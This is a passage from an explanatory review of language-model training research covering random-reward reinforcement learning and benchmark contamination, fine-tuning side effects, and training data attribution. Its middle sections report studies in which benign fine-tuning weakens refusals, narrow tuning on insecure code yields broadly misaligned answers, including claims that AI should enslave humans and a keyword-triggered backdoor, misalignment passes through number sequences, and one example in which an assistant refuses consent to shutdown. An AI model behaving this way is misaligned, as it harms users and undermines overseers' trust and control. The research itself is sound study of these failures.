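Some of the improvement may come from how researchers measured the model before training. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models score much worse when the question appears inside the official chat template, the markers that frame it as part of a conversation. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only brought it up to the score it had without the template before training. Shao and colleagues' post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* describes an irrelevant prompt that, without any training, improved the model's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over the default prompt.

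Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores in several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, and official or standardised results for the same models. They argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat what ordinary prompting achieves without training. Chen and colleagues cite a further objection from Oertell and colleagues, whose own random-reward runs did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

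The 21.4-point gain partly reflects how badly the default prompt suited the model, which gave it a low starting score. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Wu and colleagues used the same set-up for Llama and saw no comparable gain.

### Had the model already seen the test?

Wu and colleagues suspected that Qwen's training text contained the test problems. They gave each model the first 60% of every MATH-500 problem and asked it to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama3.1-8B in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. In one case, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B was given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It reproduced the rest of the question exactly, which is about whether 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and then solved it.

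The researchers repeated the test on a May 2025 version of LiveMathBench, which came out after Qwen2.5. Qwen's exact completion rate fell to 0%, the same as Llama's. It also fell from 20% on the 2024 AIME questions to 0% on the 2025 ones. Mathematical skill would not explain such a sharp difference between old and new problems, though it might allow an occasional correct guess at how a problem ends. The evidence that Qwen had seen MATH-500 is strong.

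To test whether this exposure caused the gains from random rewards, Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Each problem combined additions, subtractions, multiplications and divisions on numbers from 0 to 100 and their fractions, squares and cubes. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of a given length and tested it on 300 others. Since the answers were often long decimals, the reward for correct answers gave partial credit for close ones. With this reward, the model improved steadily and surpassed the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards made training unstable and produced marginal gains at best, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse.

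Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical ability, explains Qwen's improvement. Their experiment is better evidence for the role of contamination than against a role for mathematical ability. Working out a long decimal differs from solving a competition problem, where choosing a better method can change the result. Training might help a model on competition problems by strengthening a good habit that the model doesn't have for long decimals.

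Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for memorisation inside the model. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on wrong answers, its perplexity on MATH-500 answers fell while its perplexity on the full text, including the question, rose. Both rose in Llama and OLMo. They then copied the trained model's internal activity into the original model, layer by layer, to find where the newly correct answers came from. The answers appeared to come from layers 18 to 20, and scaling particular neurons there raised or lowered performance on the contaminated problems. They found no comparable pattern in Llama.

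Yan and colleagues treated a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. This partly assumes what they wanted to show, which weakens the result as independent evidence. Their comparison with LiveMathBench is stronger evidence. The model made small gains there on the same problems whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, and the researchers tentatively attribute these gains to better formatting or abilities the model was not yet using.

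The contamination and clipping explanations can both be true. If a model has memorised an answer, it already gives the answer's tokens very high probability, and Wu and colleagues argue that clipping boosts such tokens. On their ten-step arithmetic problems, typical token probabilities were around 0.5, a level at which clipping gives no such boost.

### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues offer a third explanation, based on how often the model is right before training. If a coin toss decides whether each answer is rewarded, a group of eight answers with two right will have three wrong answers rewarded on average. With seven right, the average falls to 0.5. Misdirected rewards therefore do less harm to a stronger model, which has a better chance of improving. In their experiments, random rewards also produced gains in Llama models and in QwQ, a reasoning model from Alibaba.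 They take this as evidence that contamination in Qwen-Math cannot be the whole explanation.

However, their main test was again MATH-500, so those gains do not show how the models would do on unfamiliar problems. The argument is also more convincing about why a strong model would suffer less harm than about why the model improves. If starting accuracy were all that mattered, two models with the same score should respond similarly to training.

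### Two checkpoints with the same score

Mao and colleagues tested this on 37 checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, from early pretraining to the end of mid-training. They generated 1,000 word problems from templates and held back 200 for testing. In one problem, Victor buys three pages at $8 each, and the model has to work out his change from $84. They trained each checkpoint with LoRA for 500 steps, using four seeds with correct rewards and eight with rewards decided by coin toss. The table gives the accuracy of some checkpoints before training and the range of final results across seeds.

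| Training tokens so far | Before (%) | After correct rewards (%) | After coin tosses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 billion | 0.5 | 0–2 | 0–2 |
| 462 billion | 3.5 | 3.5–8.5 | 0–4.5 |
| 839 billion | 3.5 | 16.5–55 | 1.5–4 |
| 3,896 billion (end of pretraining) | 2.5 | 61.5–90.5 | 2–13 |
| 5 billion into mid-training | 13.5 | 98.5–100 | 2.5–77.5 |
| 50 billion into mid-training | 20.5 | 99–100 | 0–23.5 |

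The checkpoints at 462 and 839 billion tokens both scored 3.5% before fine-tuning, but their best runs with correct rewards reached 8.5% and 55%, respectively. Even the worst run from the later checkpoint beat the best run from the earlier one. As in Sun and Dredze's experiments, the extra pretraining helped in a way that the base model's score did not show, so a developer comparing the checkpoints by accuracy would have had no reason to prefer the later one.

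Rewards assigned by coin toss had little effect until mid-training. None of the 200 random-reward runs from pretraining checkpoints ended at 50% accuracy or higher, but 15 of the 96 from mid-training checkpoints did. The gains were erratic. Another 20 mid-training runs reached 50% but later fell below it. Averaged over seeds, random rewards raised accuracy by more than ten points at only three of the twelve mid-training checkpoints.

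Random updates can improve a model in an individual run because they cancel only on average, and in any one run they add up to a random walk through the weights. Mao and colleagues show mathematically that the spread of these updates depends on the model and the prompts, because each update makes some of the model's own answers more or less likely. If the model already produces a useful method some of the time, a few lucky updates may make that method common, but unlucky ones can destroy it.

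This variation may also explain why Shao and colleagues saw no benefit from random rewards in OLMo. Mao and colleagues extended the experiment to 32 seeds at the last mid-training checkpoint in the table. Three runs gained more than ten points and 15 fell to 5% or below, so a researcher who tried only a few seeds would probably have seen no improvement.

### Identical answers and rewards

In ordinary reinforcement learning, each model trains on its own answers, so a better model also trains on better answers. To remove this difference, Mao and colleagues took the checkpoint from the end of pretraining and the one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training, collected answers from each, and assigned the rewards by coin toss. They then trained both checkpoints on the same answers with the same rewards, running 16 repetitions for each set of answers.

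| Source of answers | Checkpoint trained | Standard score, before → after (%) | Score on first answer only, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Pretraining | 2.5 → 3.1 | 41.5 → 28.8 |
| Pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5 → 18.0 | 14.5 → 38.4 |
| Mid-training | Pretraining | 2.5 → 5.4 | 41.5 → 21.2 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5 → 27.2 | 14.5 → 39.3 |

The mid-training checkpoint gained more on average from training on either set of answers. One of its runs reached 80% when trained on answers written by the lower-scoring checkpoint, which never finished above 9.5% when trained on those same answers. Both checkpoints received exactly the same chance rewards for wrong answers, so those rewards can't explain the gap.

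The statistical evidence is weaker than it appears from the averages. Of six preplanned comparisons, only one remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In that comparison, which used the pretraining checkpoint's answers, the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more than the pretraining checkpoint's, whether up or down. The evidence that the two checkpoints respond differently is therefore stronger than the evidence that one reliably improves more.

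The last column of the table shows a problem with the scoring. These models often answer a question and then invent another, and the standard scorer could pick up a number from the invented one. When the researchers scored only the text before the invented question, the pretraining checkpoint started at 41.5%, far ahead of the other, and got worse with training. The two checkpoints still diverge, but their starting order is the reverse of what it was under the standard scorer. The same problem could affect the two checkpoints that scored 3.5%, so their abilities may not have been equal.

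### Why contamination is not the whole explanation

The gains on synthetic problems show that random rewards can help even when a model has not memorised the test answers. Mao and colleagues generated the numbers and the stories themselves, so a model could not retrieve the answer to the problem about Victor's purchase from its training text. Yan and colleagues found no sign of memorisation when they gave OLMo 2 partial questions from the standard tests.

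In a second experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. With coin-toss rewards, 4 of 32 OLMo runs gained more than ten points on real problems, and one rose from about 20% to 68.5%. When the whole prompt consisted of random tokens, no run gained or lost more than ten points. The average score with the instruction ended slightly below where it started, so the instruction made scores vary more without raising them on average. The two setups also drew their random tokens from slightly different sets, so the instruction may not explain the whole difference.

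The researchers repeated this on two of the models in the dispute. With the instruction and random tokens, four of eight Qwen2.5-7B runs gained more than ten points on the synthetic problems, and the best reached 91.5%. One Llama-3.1-8B run reached 64%, but three others fell to 5% or lower. Both models can therefore improve under random rewards on problems they have not seen, though Llama does so less often.

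The models' gains may still be fairly superficial. All 15 of the OLMo runs that finished at 50% or more scored below 50% when the answer also had to appear on a line in the requested form, and 11 of them scored zero. The answers that the lenient scorer accepted did contain correct numbers, so the gains were more than noise, but some of the improvement may come from changes in how the models present and end their answers.

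### Contaminating models on purpose

None of these experiments controlled how much test material a model had seen. Kocyigit and Yildirim (2026) controlled this in *The Impact of Post-training on Data Contamination*, using small Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 models with 0.5 to 4 billion parameters. They trained two versions of each model on another 25 billion tokens. For one version, the first 2 billion tokens included five copies of the test questions from GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and MBPP, a set of Python exercises.

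The contaminated version's scores jumped after it was trained on the test questions, but by the end of the 25 billion tokens the advantage had almost disappeared. Kocyigit and Yildirim then fine-tuned both versions on separate, uncontaminated practice questions, and the advantage returned, exceeding two points for nearly every model and reaching about four for the smallest. A base model can therefore show no benefit from contamination and still benefit from it after fine-tuning. This helps explain how Qwen could have been trained on the MATH-500 answers and still scored only 49.4%, a puzzle that Yan and colleagues raise.

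The type of fine-tuning also mattered. After supervised fine-tuning, the contaminated models did better only on the tests they had seen. After GRPO with correct rewards, they also did somewhat better on related tests that the researchers had not leaked (GSMPlus for mathematics and HumanEval for code). In larger models, the advantage was more specific to the leaked mathematics test after supervised fine-tuning and less specific to it after GRPO. Kocyigit and Yildirim suggest that the leaked questions also served as good practice, in exactly the format of the later tests.

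GSMPlus consists of altered GSM8K questions, however, so improvement there may partly reflect familiarity with the originals. The error estimates also leave out variation between training seeds, which was large in the OLMo experiments. Nobody had added test questions to the new text used to train the "clean" models, but what Alibaba and Google had included in earlier training remained unknown.

### Why the dispute over Qwen continues

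Researchers could compare many stages of OLMo 2's training and look up what had changed between them. The mid-training data included the GSM8K practice questions and other synthetic problems in the same style, so familiarity with such problems, without knowledge of their specific answers, probably prepared the model to improve under random rewards. But the learning-rate schedule changed at the same point, so the public record narrows down the cause without isolating it. Someone could test the effect of the arithmetic problems by repeating mid-training without them, since the data is open.

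For Qwen2.5, outsiders have only the finished weights. They can show that the model reproduces MATH-500 problems, but not how often it saw them, at what stage, or with what solutions. They also cannot search its training text for the code-filled solutions that Shao and colleagues suspect it contains. In their revised abstract of February 2026, Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping that amplifies existing habits, and accept that large gains on Qwen need not reflect a real improvement in capability. Wu and colleagues attribute the gains mainly to memorised answers. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) describes the question as open because the competing studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models.

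The results on synthetic problems rule out the strongest version of the contamination argument, that Qwen gains from random rewards only when it has memorised the test. They do not show how much of the original 21.4-point gain came from memorised answers, writing more code or adjusting to the prompt. The direct way to find out would be to retrain Qwen without the leaked problems and repeat the experiment, but only Alibaba has the data to do that.

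## What else can change when a model is fine-tuned on a narrow task?

The experiments with random rewards measured skill at mathematics, which the training was meant to improve. Fine-tuning can also change behaviour that has no obvious connection to the task. A model tuned on everyday instructions may start explaining how to rob a bank, and one trained on some new place names may no longer answer correctly when asked which country Milan is in. Developers usually discover such changes only if they test for them, and they can't test for everything.

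### Harmless data can weaken refusals

Companies train chat models to refuse requests for help with crimes and other harmful acts. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) showed that a customer can weaken these refusals by accident. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat for one pass through Alpaca, a popular set of general instructions with answers. Before and after fine-tuning, they sent each model 330 harmful requests, and GPT-4 rated the replies for harm from 1 to 5. The share of replies with the worst rating rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on Dolly, a similar dataset, had a somewhat smaller effect.

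Refusals weakened unevenly across subjects. Both models answered requests about malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning more often than other harmful requests, whichever harmless dataset they were fine-tuned on. Qi and colleagues suspected that the companies' safety data covered these subjects less well, but thought the pretraining text might equally be responsible, and they could not tell without access to either set of data.

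Later work shows that the effect depends on both the dataset and the starting model. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 fine-tuned versions of eight chat models, using five harmless datasets and three seeds. Refusals weakened in 84 versions, meaning that compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. In the main experiment, which used LoRA and only 1,600 examples, the Alpaca dataset weakened refusals in all 21 versions trained on it, Dolly in 18 of 21, and a set of coding instructions in 15 of 21. Medical exam questions did not weaken refusals in any version, and school word problems from GSM8K did so in only one model, OLMo 2 13B, where compliance rose by 23 to 35 points.

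The table shows how differently some of the models responded to the same 15 runs.

| Model | Harmful requests met before tuning (%) | Versions with weakened refusals (of 15) | Harmful requests met by those versions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 | 9 | 34.0–59.0 |
| Ministral 8B | 24.3 | 9 | 46.2–91.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 7.3 | 4 | 18.1–23.6 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 1.0 | 10 | 11.8–47.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.1 | 9 | 13.2–21.9 |

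Llama and Qwen3 32B both refused almost all harmful requests before fine-tuning, but Llama's refusal rate fell far more. A developer could not have predicted this from the models' original refusal rates. With the same model and dataset, results typically differed by 5 points between the three random seeds, and in one case by 26, so a single safe run does not show that a recipe is safe. Training all the weights weakened refusals more than LoRA did in the two models tested, which then complied with 41% to 84% of harmful requests.

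Qi and colleagues suggested that the model might be forgetting its safety training. To see what had been lost, Cao and colleagues fitted a probe to each original model to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, then applied it unchanged to the tuned versions. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. At the last token of the request, the probe worked as well as before in all 138 versions, including one that complied with 92% of harmful requests. But at the last token before the answer, versions with weakened refusals typically kept only 38% of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, compared with 87% in the others.

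The tuned models therefore still internally distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, but they refuse fewer of the harmful ones. A probe can show what information the activations contain but not whether the model uses it, so the exact cause of the drop in refusals remains uncertain. The results do, however, rule out the simplest account of forgetting, in which the model loses this distinction.

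Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning*, examined whether the original safety data helps explain the collapse. Companies do not publish their safety data, so the researchers trained their own safe versions of Llama 2 7B, one with the 5,000 safety examples most similar to the later fine-tuning data and one with the 5,000 least similar. After fine-tuning on Alpaca, the model with similar safety data gave harmful answers to 44.7% of test requests, and the other to 39.7%. The gap reached ten percentage points when they also mixed safety examples into the fine-tuning data. But with only 1,000 safety examples, a random selection did worse than either extreme (56.3%, against 48.3% and 45.3%). Similarity may matter, but it is a weak predictor, and a fine-tuner who lacks the safety data cannot measure it.

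### Emergent misalignment

In February 2025, Betley et al. reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that after they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code, it began to give malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment more fully and extends it.

The training set contained 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no warning about it. As expected, the tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time for new coding requests. The researchers then asked it eight open questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. They used a separate GPT-4o model to score the answers for harm and discarded incoherent ones. Some answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, dangerous advice or praise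 for Nazi ideology. Under this scoring, 20% of the tuned model's answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's.

In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The flaws alone therefore could not be responsible. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the answers imply, since a malicious assistant would write code with hidden flaws. The effect also differs from a weakened tendency to refuse harmful requests. Models trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests, while models trained to comply with such requests did not become broadly malicious.

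The same 6,000 examples produced a rate of about 50% in GPT-4.1 and close to zero in weaker models. Other researchers have found the effect in Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, using datasets of bad medical or financial advice. The effect grew with model size, except in the Gemma family.

A developer could easily miss the problem. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers as Python code, which resembled the training data, misalignment increased in every model trained on insecure code, including some that had seemed unaffected. They also trained a model to misbehave only when a particular word appeared in the request. Stopping training early did not solve the problem in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, because bad answers became more likely while the model was still learning the coding task.

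Most of these experiments used artificial datasets in which every example was bad. Betley and colleagues cite one study in which at least 75% of the examples had to be insecure before broad misalignment appeared, so a few flawed examples in a sound dataset may do little. Human-written data can also cause broad misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on chemistry answers people had posted on a public question-and-answer site. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, and even the most upvoted ones caused some.

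### How far the original training decides the outcome

Fine-tuning on a narrow task can make a model misaligned even if it has had no safety training. Betley and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. The tuned models answered every question with code, so the researchers placed their questions inside a small web program for the models to complete. Models trained on insecure code often gave misaligned answers, at a higher rate than the safety-trained version of the same model. Models trained on secure code did so far less. The loss of earlier safety training, which the title of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) suggests as an explanation, therefore cannot be the only cause.

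The effect therefore doesn't require safety training, though the erosion of that training may still contribute. The comparison is rough because a malicious line in a program can count as both insecure code and a misaligned answer. The base model may also have seen instructions during mid-training, as Olmo 3's base model did.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether they could predict a model's behavior after narrow tuning from the model before it was tuned. They mainly used two 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models and the base models behind them. For each test question, they recorded the earlier model's activations, measured them along 150 random directions, and fitted a linear formula to predict how harmless the tuned model's answers would be. On questions left out of the fitting, the formula explained 20% to 50% of the variation in scores. The base model's scores also correlated weakly with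 the tuned model's, at about 0.3.

This predicts which questions a model will answer harmfully, not whether a given model is vulnerable. It also doesn't prove that pretraining caused the differences between questions, because activations reflect what a question is about, and some questions leave more room for a harmful answer. For example, a request for financial advice allows a plausible but ruinous reply, whereas a request to summarise a passage of mathematics hardly does. The tuning data also affected the scores, since different harmful datasets produced different patterns across questions.

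Stronger evidence about pretraining requires changing the pretraining data, which is too expensive with large models. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, did this with a small GPT-2 model and an artificial language. Each prompt described a sequence of steps, and each task was a rule for choosing some of them. Every task had two possible answers, such as the last step or the first. They labelled one "aligned" and the other "misaligned", though neither was better in itself. They pretrained the model on a mixture of both, then trained it to always give the aligned answer. Finally, they trained it to give the misaligned answer for one task in one domain (a set of steps with its own ordering rules) and measured how often it gave the misaligned answer in other domains.

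Raising the misaligned share of the pretraining data from 32.5% to 100% roughly doubled the spread to other domains on the hardest task, from about 7% to 15%. Part of that increase could be because the model learned the unwanted answer better in the training domain, but the spread also grew relative to the rate there, from 20% to 37%. On the easiest task, the spread stayed between 15% and 18% across the pretraining mixtures.

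In this small world, two models that had both learned to give the wanted answer could respond differently to later tuning because of what they had seen in pretraining. It is unknown whether the same holds for large models and real misconduct. In a comparison of only six tasks, the unwanted answer generally spread more widely when the model had learned the task well, which agrees with the finding that emergent misalignment is stronger in more capable models.

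Askin and colleagues also fine-tuned ordinary models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on harmful answers about medicine, finance or sport. The harmful behavior spread more readily to other subjects than to other kinds of request. A developer who has fine-tuned a model to give medical advice should therefore check its financial advice as well as its medical summaries.

Reading a dataset before training gives little warning of its side effects. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, showed machine-learning researchers datasets that looked ordinary and asked them to predict a side effect of training on them. The researchers were right in 63% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. Ye and colleagues had searched for surprising cases, so typical datasets may be easier to judge. But the paper also cites a case from practice, in which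 a dataset of business skills made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 less honest.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In some cases, reading the fine-tuning data would not reveal what a model will learn from it. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026), in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, instructed a "teacher" model, GPT-4.1 nano, to prefer owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain number sequence, then fine-tuned a "student", another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named the owl 12% of the time before fine-tuning and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Fine-tuning on numbers from a teacher without that instruction had no comparable effect. The researchers call this kind of transfer subliminal learning.

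Harmful traits can pass in the same way. Cloud and colleagues made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, had it generate numbers, and deleted 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. A fresh copy of GPT-4.1 trained on the remaining numbers gave misaligned answers about 10% of the time, roughly ten times as often as the controls. The test questions asked for replies in a format similar to the training data, which probably raised the figure. In another experiment, the misaligned model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the correct and innocuous ones. A model trained on these gave misaligned answers about 8% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the controls.

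The transfer depends on the student and teacher having started from the same weights, and a short calculation shows why. Let w be those weights and d the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the model's outputs on the training prompts respond to small changes in each weight. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student trains to match them under a squared-error loss, its first step is proportional to J′Jd. The overlap between this step and the teacher's change is

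d′(J′Jd) = |Jd|²

which can't be negative. Whatever the prompts are about, copying the teacher moves the student's weights partly in the direction of the teacher's change, unless that change has no effect at all on the outputs. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J, and the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is no longer Jd, so the overlap could have either sign.

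Cloud and colleagues proved a more general version of this result, but only for a single small training step. Their experiments fit the prediction. Training one type of model on numbers from another did not transfer a preference, except between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, which reportedly share a starting point. Putting the numbers in a prompt without training also had no effect. Results were less consistent in Qwen and Gemma models, where some animal preferences did not transfer at all.

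Misalignment passed more strongly in experiments by Askin and colleagues, who trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers from misaligned copies of itself after another model had filtered out harmful answers. On average, the students gave misaligned answers 57.6% of the time, compared with 6.7% for the original model. Some slightly bad advice may have survived the filter, but students trained on solutions to mathematics problems still gave misaligned answers 25.6% of the time. Students also became misaligned when they wrote their own answers and the teacher supplied only the probability of each token.

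Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, so they need to know whether the two are related. Model releases seldom make this clear. A model may descend from another company's weights, or from an earlier version with traits its makers later tried to remove. A record of which model produced each part of the data, and which weights that model started from, would help. Publishing the training text would not solve the problem, because a reader would see only numbers or correct solutions.

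### Facts the model had not learned

Fine-tuning examples often contain facts, some of them new to the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, studied how fine-tuning on new facts affects what a model already knows. ("Hallucinations" are false statements that a model presents as true.) To find out which facts Google's PaLM 2-S already knew, they wrote ten prompts for each question, each with different worked examples. For each prompt, they collected the model's most probable answer and 16 answers chosen with some randomness. They counted a fact as unknown if none of the 170 answers was right, and as highly known if the most probable answer was right for all ten prompts. Facts in between were "maybe known" or "weakly known".

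This test doesn't require access to the training data. It is arguably better for this purpose than searching the data, because a model can fail to learn a fact that its training text contained.

Gekhman and colleagues then trained the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts and tested it on other questions. It learned the unknown ones much more slowly, and as it did so its answers to the test questions got worse. A simple formula fitted the results well:

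accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3K − 8.3U

K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model now answers correctly, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are known and half are unknown, the formula gives 40.6% when the model has learned only the known half and 36.4% when it has learned both. Stopping early therefore avoided most of the harm, as did removing the unknown facts. In the most extreme case, a model trained to completion on unknown facts alone answered 55.8% of highly known test questions correctly, compared with 98.4% for one trained on highly known facts.

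*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 models. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, peaked at 93% accuracy on well-known facts outside the training set, then fell about 15 points as it learned 8,000 new facts. Its accuracy did not fall when the training set contained only known facts.

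They also found that some new facts do far more harm than others. They invented places, assigned them to real countries and trained the model on up to a million of them. Accuracy on known facts fell by as much as 39 points when the invented names, such as "Bergadena", resembled those of real cities. It fell by no more than 4 points when the names were random strings of characters, even though the model had learned just as many facts.

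Kaplan and colleagues explain this by treating the model's knowledge as a table that links each subject to an answer. The model represents a subject by a vector k, its key. Learning a new fact changes the score of any answer y to an old question by about

η × c × (k_new · k_old)

where η is the learning rate and c depends only on the answers involved. If the two keys have nothing in common, their product is zero and the old fact is safe. If they are similar, as with Bergadena and Milan, teaching the model that Bergadena is in Greece also pushes Milan towards Greece. The account is a simplification, but it correctly predicted the order in four sets of names with different degrees of similarity. Forgetting rose from 2.1 points for the least similar to 10.3 for the most similar.

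The keys come from the original training, so two models could lose different facts after learning the same new ones. The missing data is less of an obstacle here, because a developer with the weights can measure how similar the keys are before fine-tuning.

Most of this evidence comes from short factual questions asked without reference material, which *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) also notes as a limitation. Ordinary training data seems to do less damage. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 Alpaca examples, accuracy on known facts ended 7.4 points below its peak but only 2.6 points below its starting level.

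Fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know may also teach it to guess. *Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) took 3,468 real instructions with human-written answers, split the answers into separate claims, and tested the base version of Qwen 3 4B on each one. The model could not reliably recall about a fifth of the claims that depended on knowledge. The researchers removed those claims from the answers, replaced an answer with a refusal if too little of it remained, and fine-tuned the model on the result.

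When asked for biographies of 500 people, the model trained on the original answers got only 36.0% of its claims right and declined to answer 4 times. The model trained on the rewritten answers got 56.2% right but declined 252 times. Its total number of correct claims was about half as large, 2,561 compared with 5,061, so most of the improvement came from making fewer claims. A medical service might accept fewer answers in exchange for greater accuracy, but a trivia game would not. The answers also have to be rewritten for each starting model, because models differ in which facts they have already learned well.

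## Can a model's behaviour be traced to particular training data?

A developer who discovers an unwanted side effect will want to know which training examples caused it. Training data attribution treats this as a question about a run that never took place: what would the model do if the developer had trained it without a particular example? Let S be the training data, A the training procedure and f some measure of behaviour, such as the probability of a given answer. The effect of removing an example z is

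f(A(S without z)) − f(A(S))

A model's finished weights do not determine how removing a training example would have changed it. Suppose a model outputs the mean of its training numbers. If it is trained on 2, 4 and 9, it outputs 5, and removing the 9 changes the output to 3. A model trained on 5, 5 and 5 also outputs 5, but removing one of the numbers changes nothing. The two models are identical, so nobody could tell from the model alone whether removing an example would have changed its output.

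Defining a training example's influence as the change caused by removing it creates problems even for someone who has all the data. If fifty documents state the same fact, removing any one of them may change nothing, so none counts as influential, even though the model could not reproduce the fact if all fifty were removed. Training is also partly random, and the effect of one example can be too small to distinguish from the differences between runs with different seeds. Measuring the effect directly is impractical for pretraining, because every document tested would require another full run.

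### Influence functions

Influence functions, which come from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the effect of removing an example without retraining. They start from weights that minimise the average loss over N examples and work out how that minimum would move if z counted slightly less. Extending the result to full removal, the behaviour changes by about

(1/N) × ∇f′ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

∇L(z) is the gradient of the loss on z. At the minimum, the gradients of all the examples cancel out, so removing z leaves a net gradient of the same size from the others. H is the curvature matrix of the average loss, which also governs forgetting. Multiplying the net gradient by the inverse of H converts it into a change in the weights, which is large where the loss is flat and small where it curves steeply. The gradient of the queried behaviour, ∇f, then converts that change into a change in what the model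 does.

In the mean example, the loss on a number z is ½(w − z)², its gradient is w − z, and the curvature is 1. The behaviour is w itself, so its gradient is also 1. For the number 9, the formula gives (5 − 9)/3 = −1.33, which predicts an output of 3.67, but the true output is 3. The error is large because removing a third of the data is a large change. The exact answer is (w − z)/(N − 1), so with a million examples the two formulas would give almost the same result. For the model trained on 5, 5 and 5, the formula correctly gives zero.

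For this calculation, a developer needs the original data to compute both the gradient of each candidate example and the curvature, which is an average over all of them. With the weights alone, the developer can compute only ∇f.

The assumptions also fail for real language models. Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, and many different settings of the weights may fit the data equally well, in which case H has no inverse. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) replaced H with a related matrix that always has an inverse. Their estimates therefore describe what would happen if further training changed the loss on z while penalising any departure from the model's current weights and outputs. The researchers expect such estimates to miss larger reorganisations during training.

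The size of H is a further obstacle. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 16.8 million weights, so its curvature matrix has 16.8 million rows and as many columns. Grosse and colleagues used the EK-FAC approximation, which ignores interactions between layers and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones, with about 4,096 rows each in this example. This let them study models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was 300 million, but they covered only some of the layers and searched only a fraction of the pretraining text.

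One of their queries was a conversation in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the answer but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a science-fiction scene in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay. Influence was generally spread over many passages, so a developer usually can't trace a behaviour to a single document.

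### Searching the training text

With an open-data model, anyone can instead search the training text for the words the model produced. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a public tool that does this for the Allen Institute's OLMo models. Its index lists every position in the training data, sorted by the text that follows. For each token in the model's response, the program finds the longest passage starting there that occurs word for word in the data. It keeps the matches whose words are jointly rarest, about one for every 20 tokens of the response, and retrieves up to ten documents for each.

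The tool searches 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. It needs no graphics processors, though its index is stored on 40 terabytes of fast disk. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open the web pages that contained the same words and judge how reliable those pages were.

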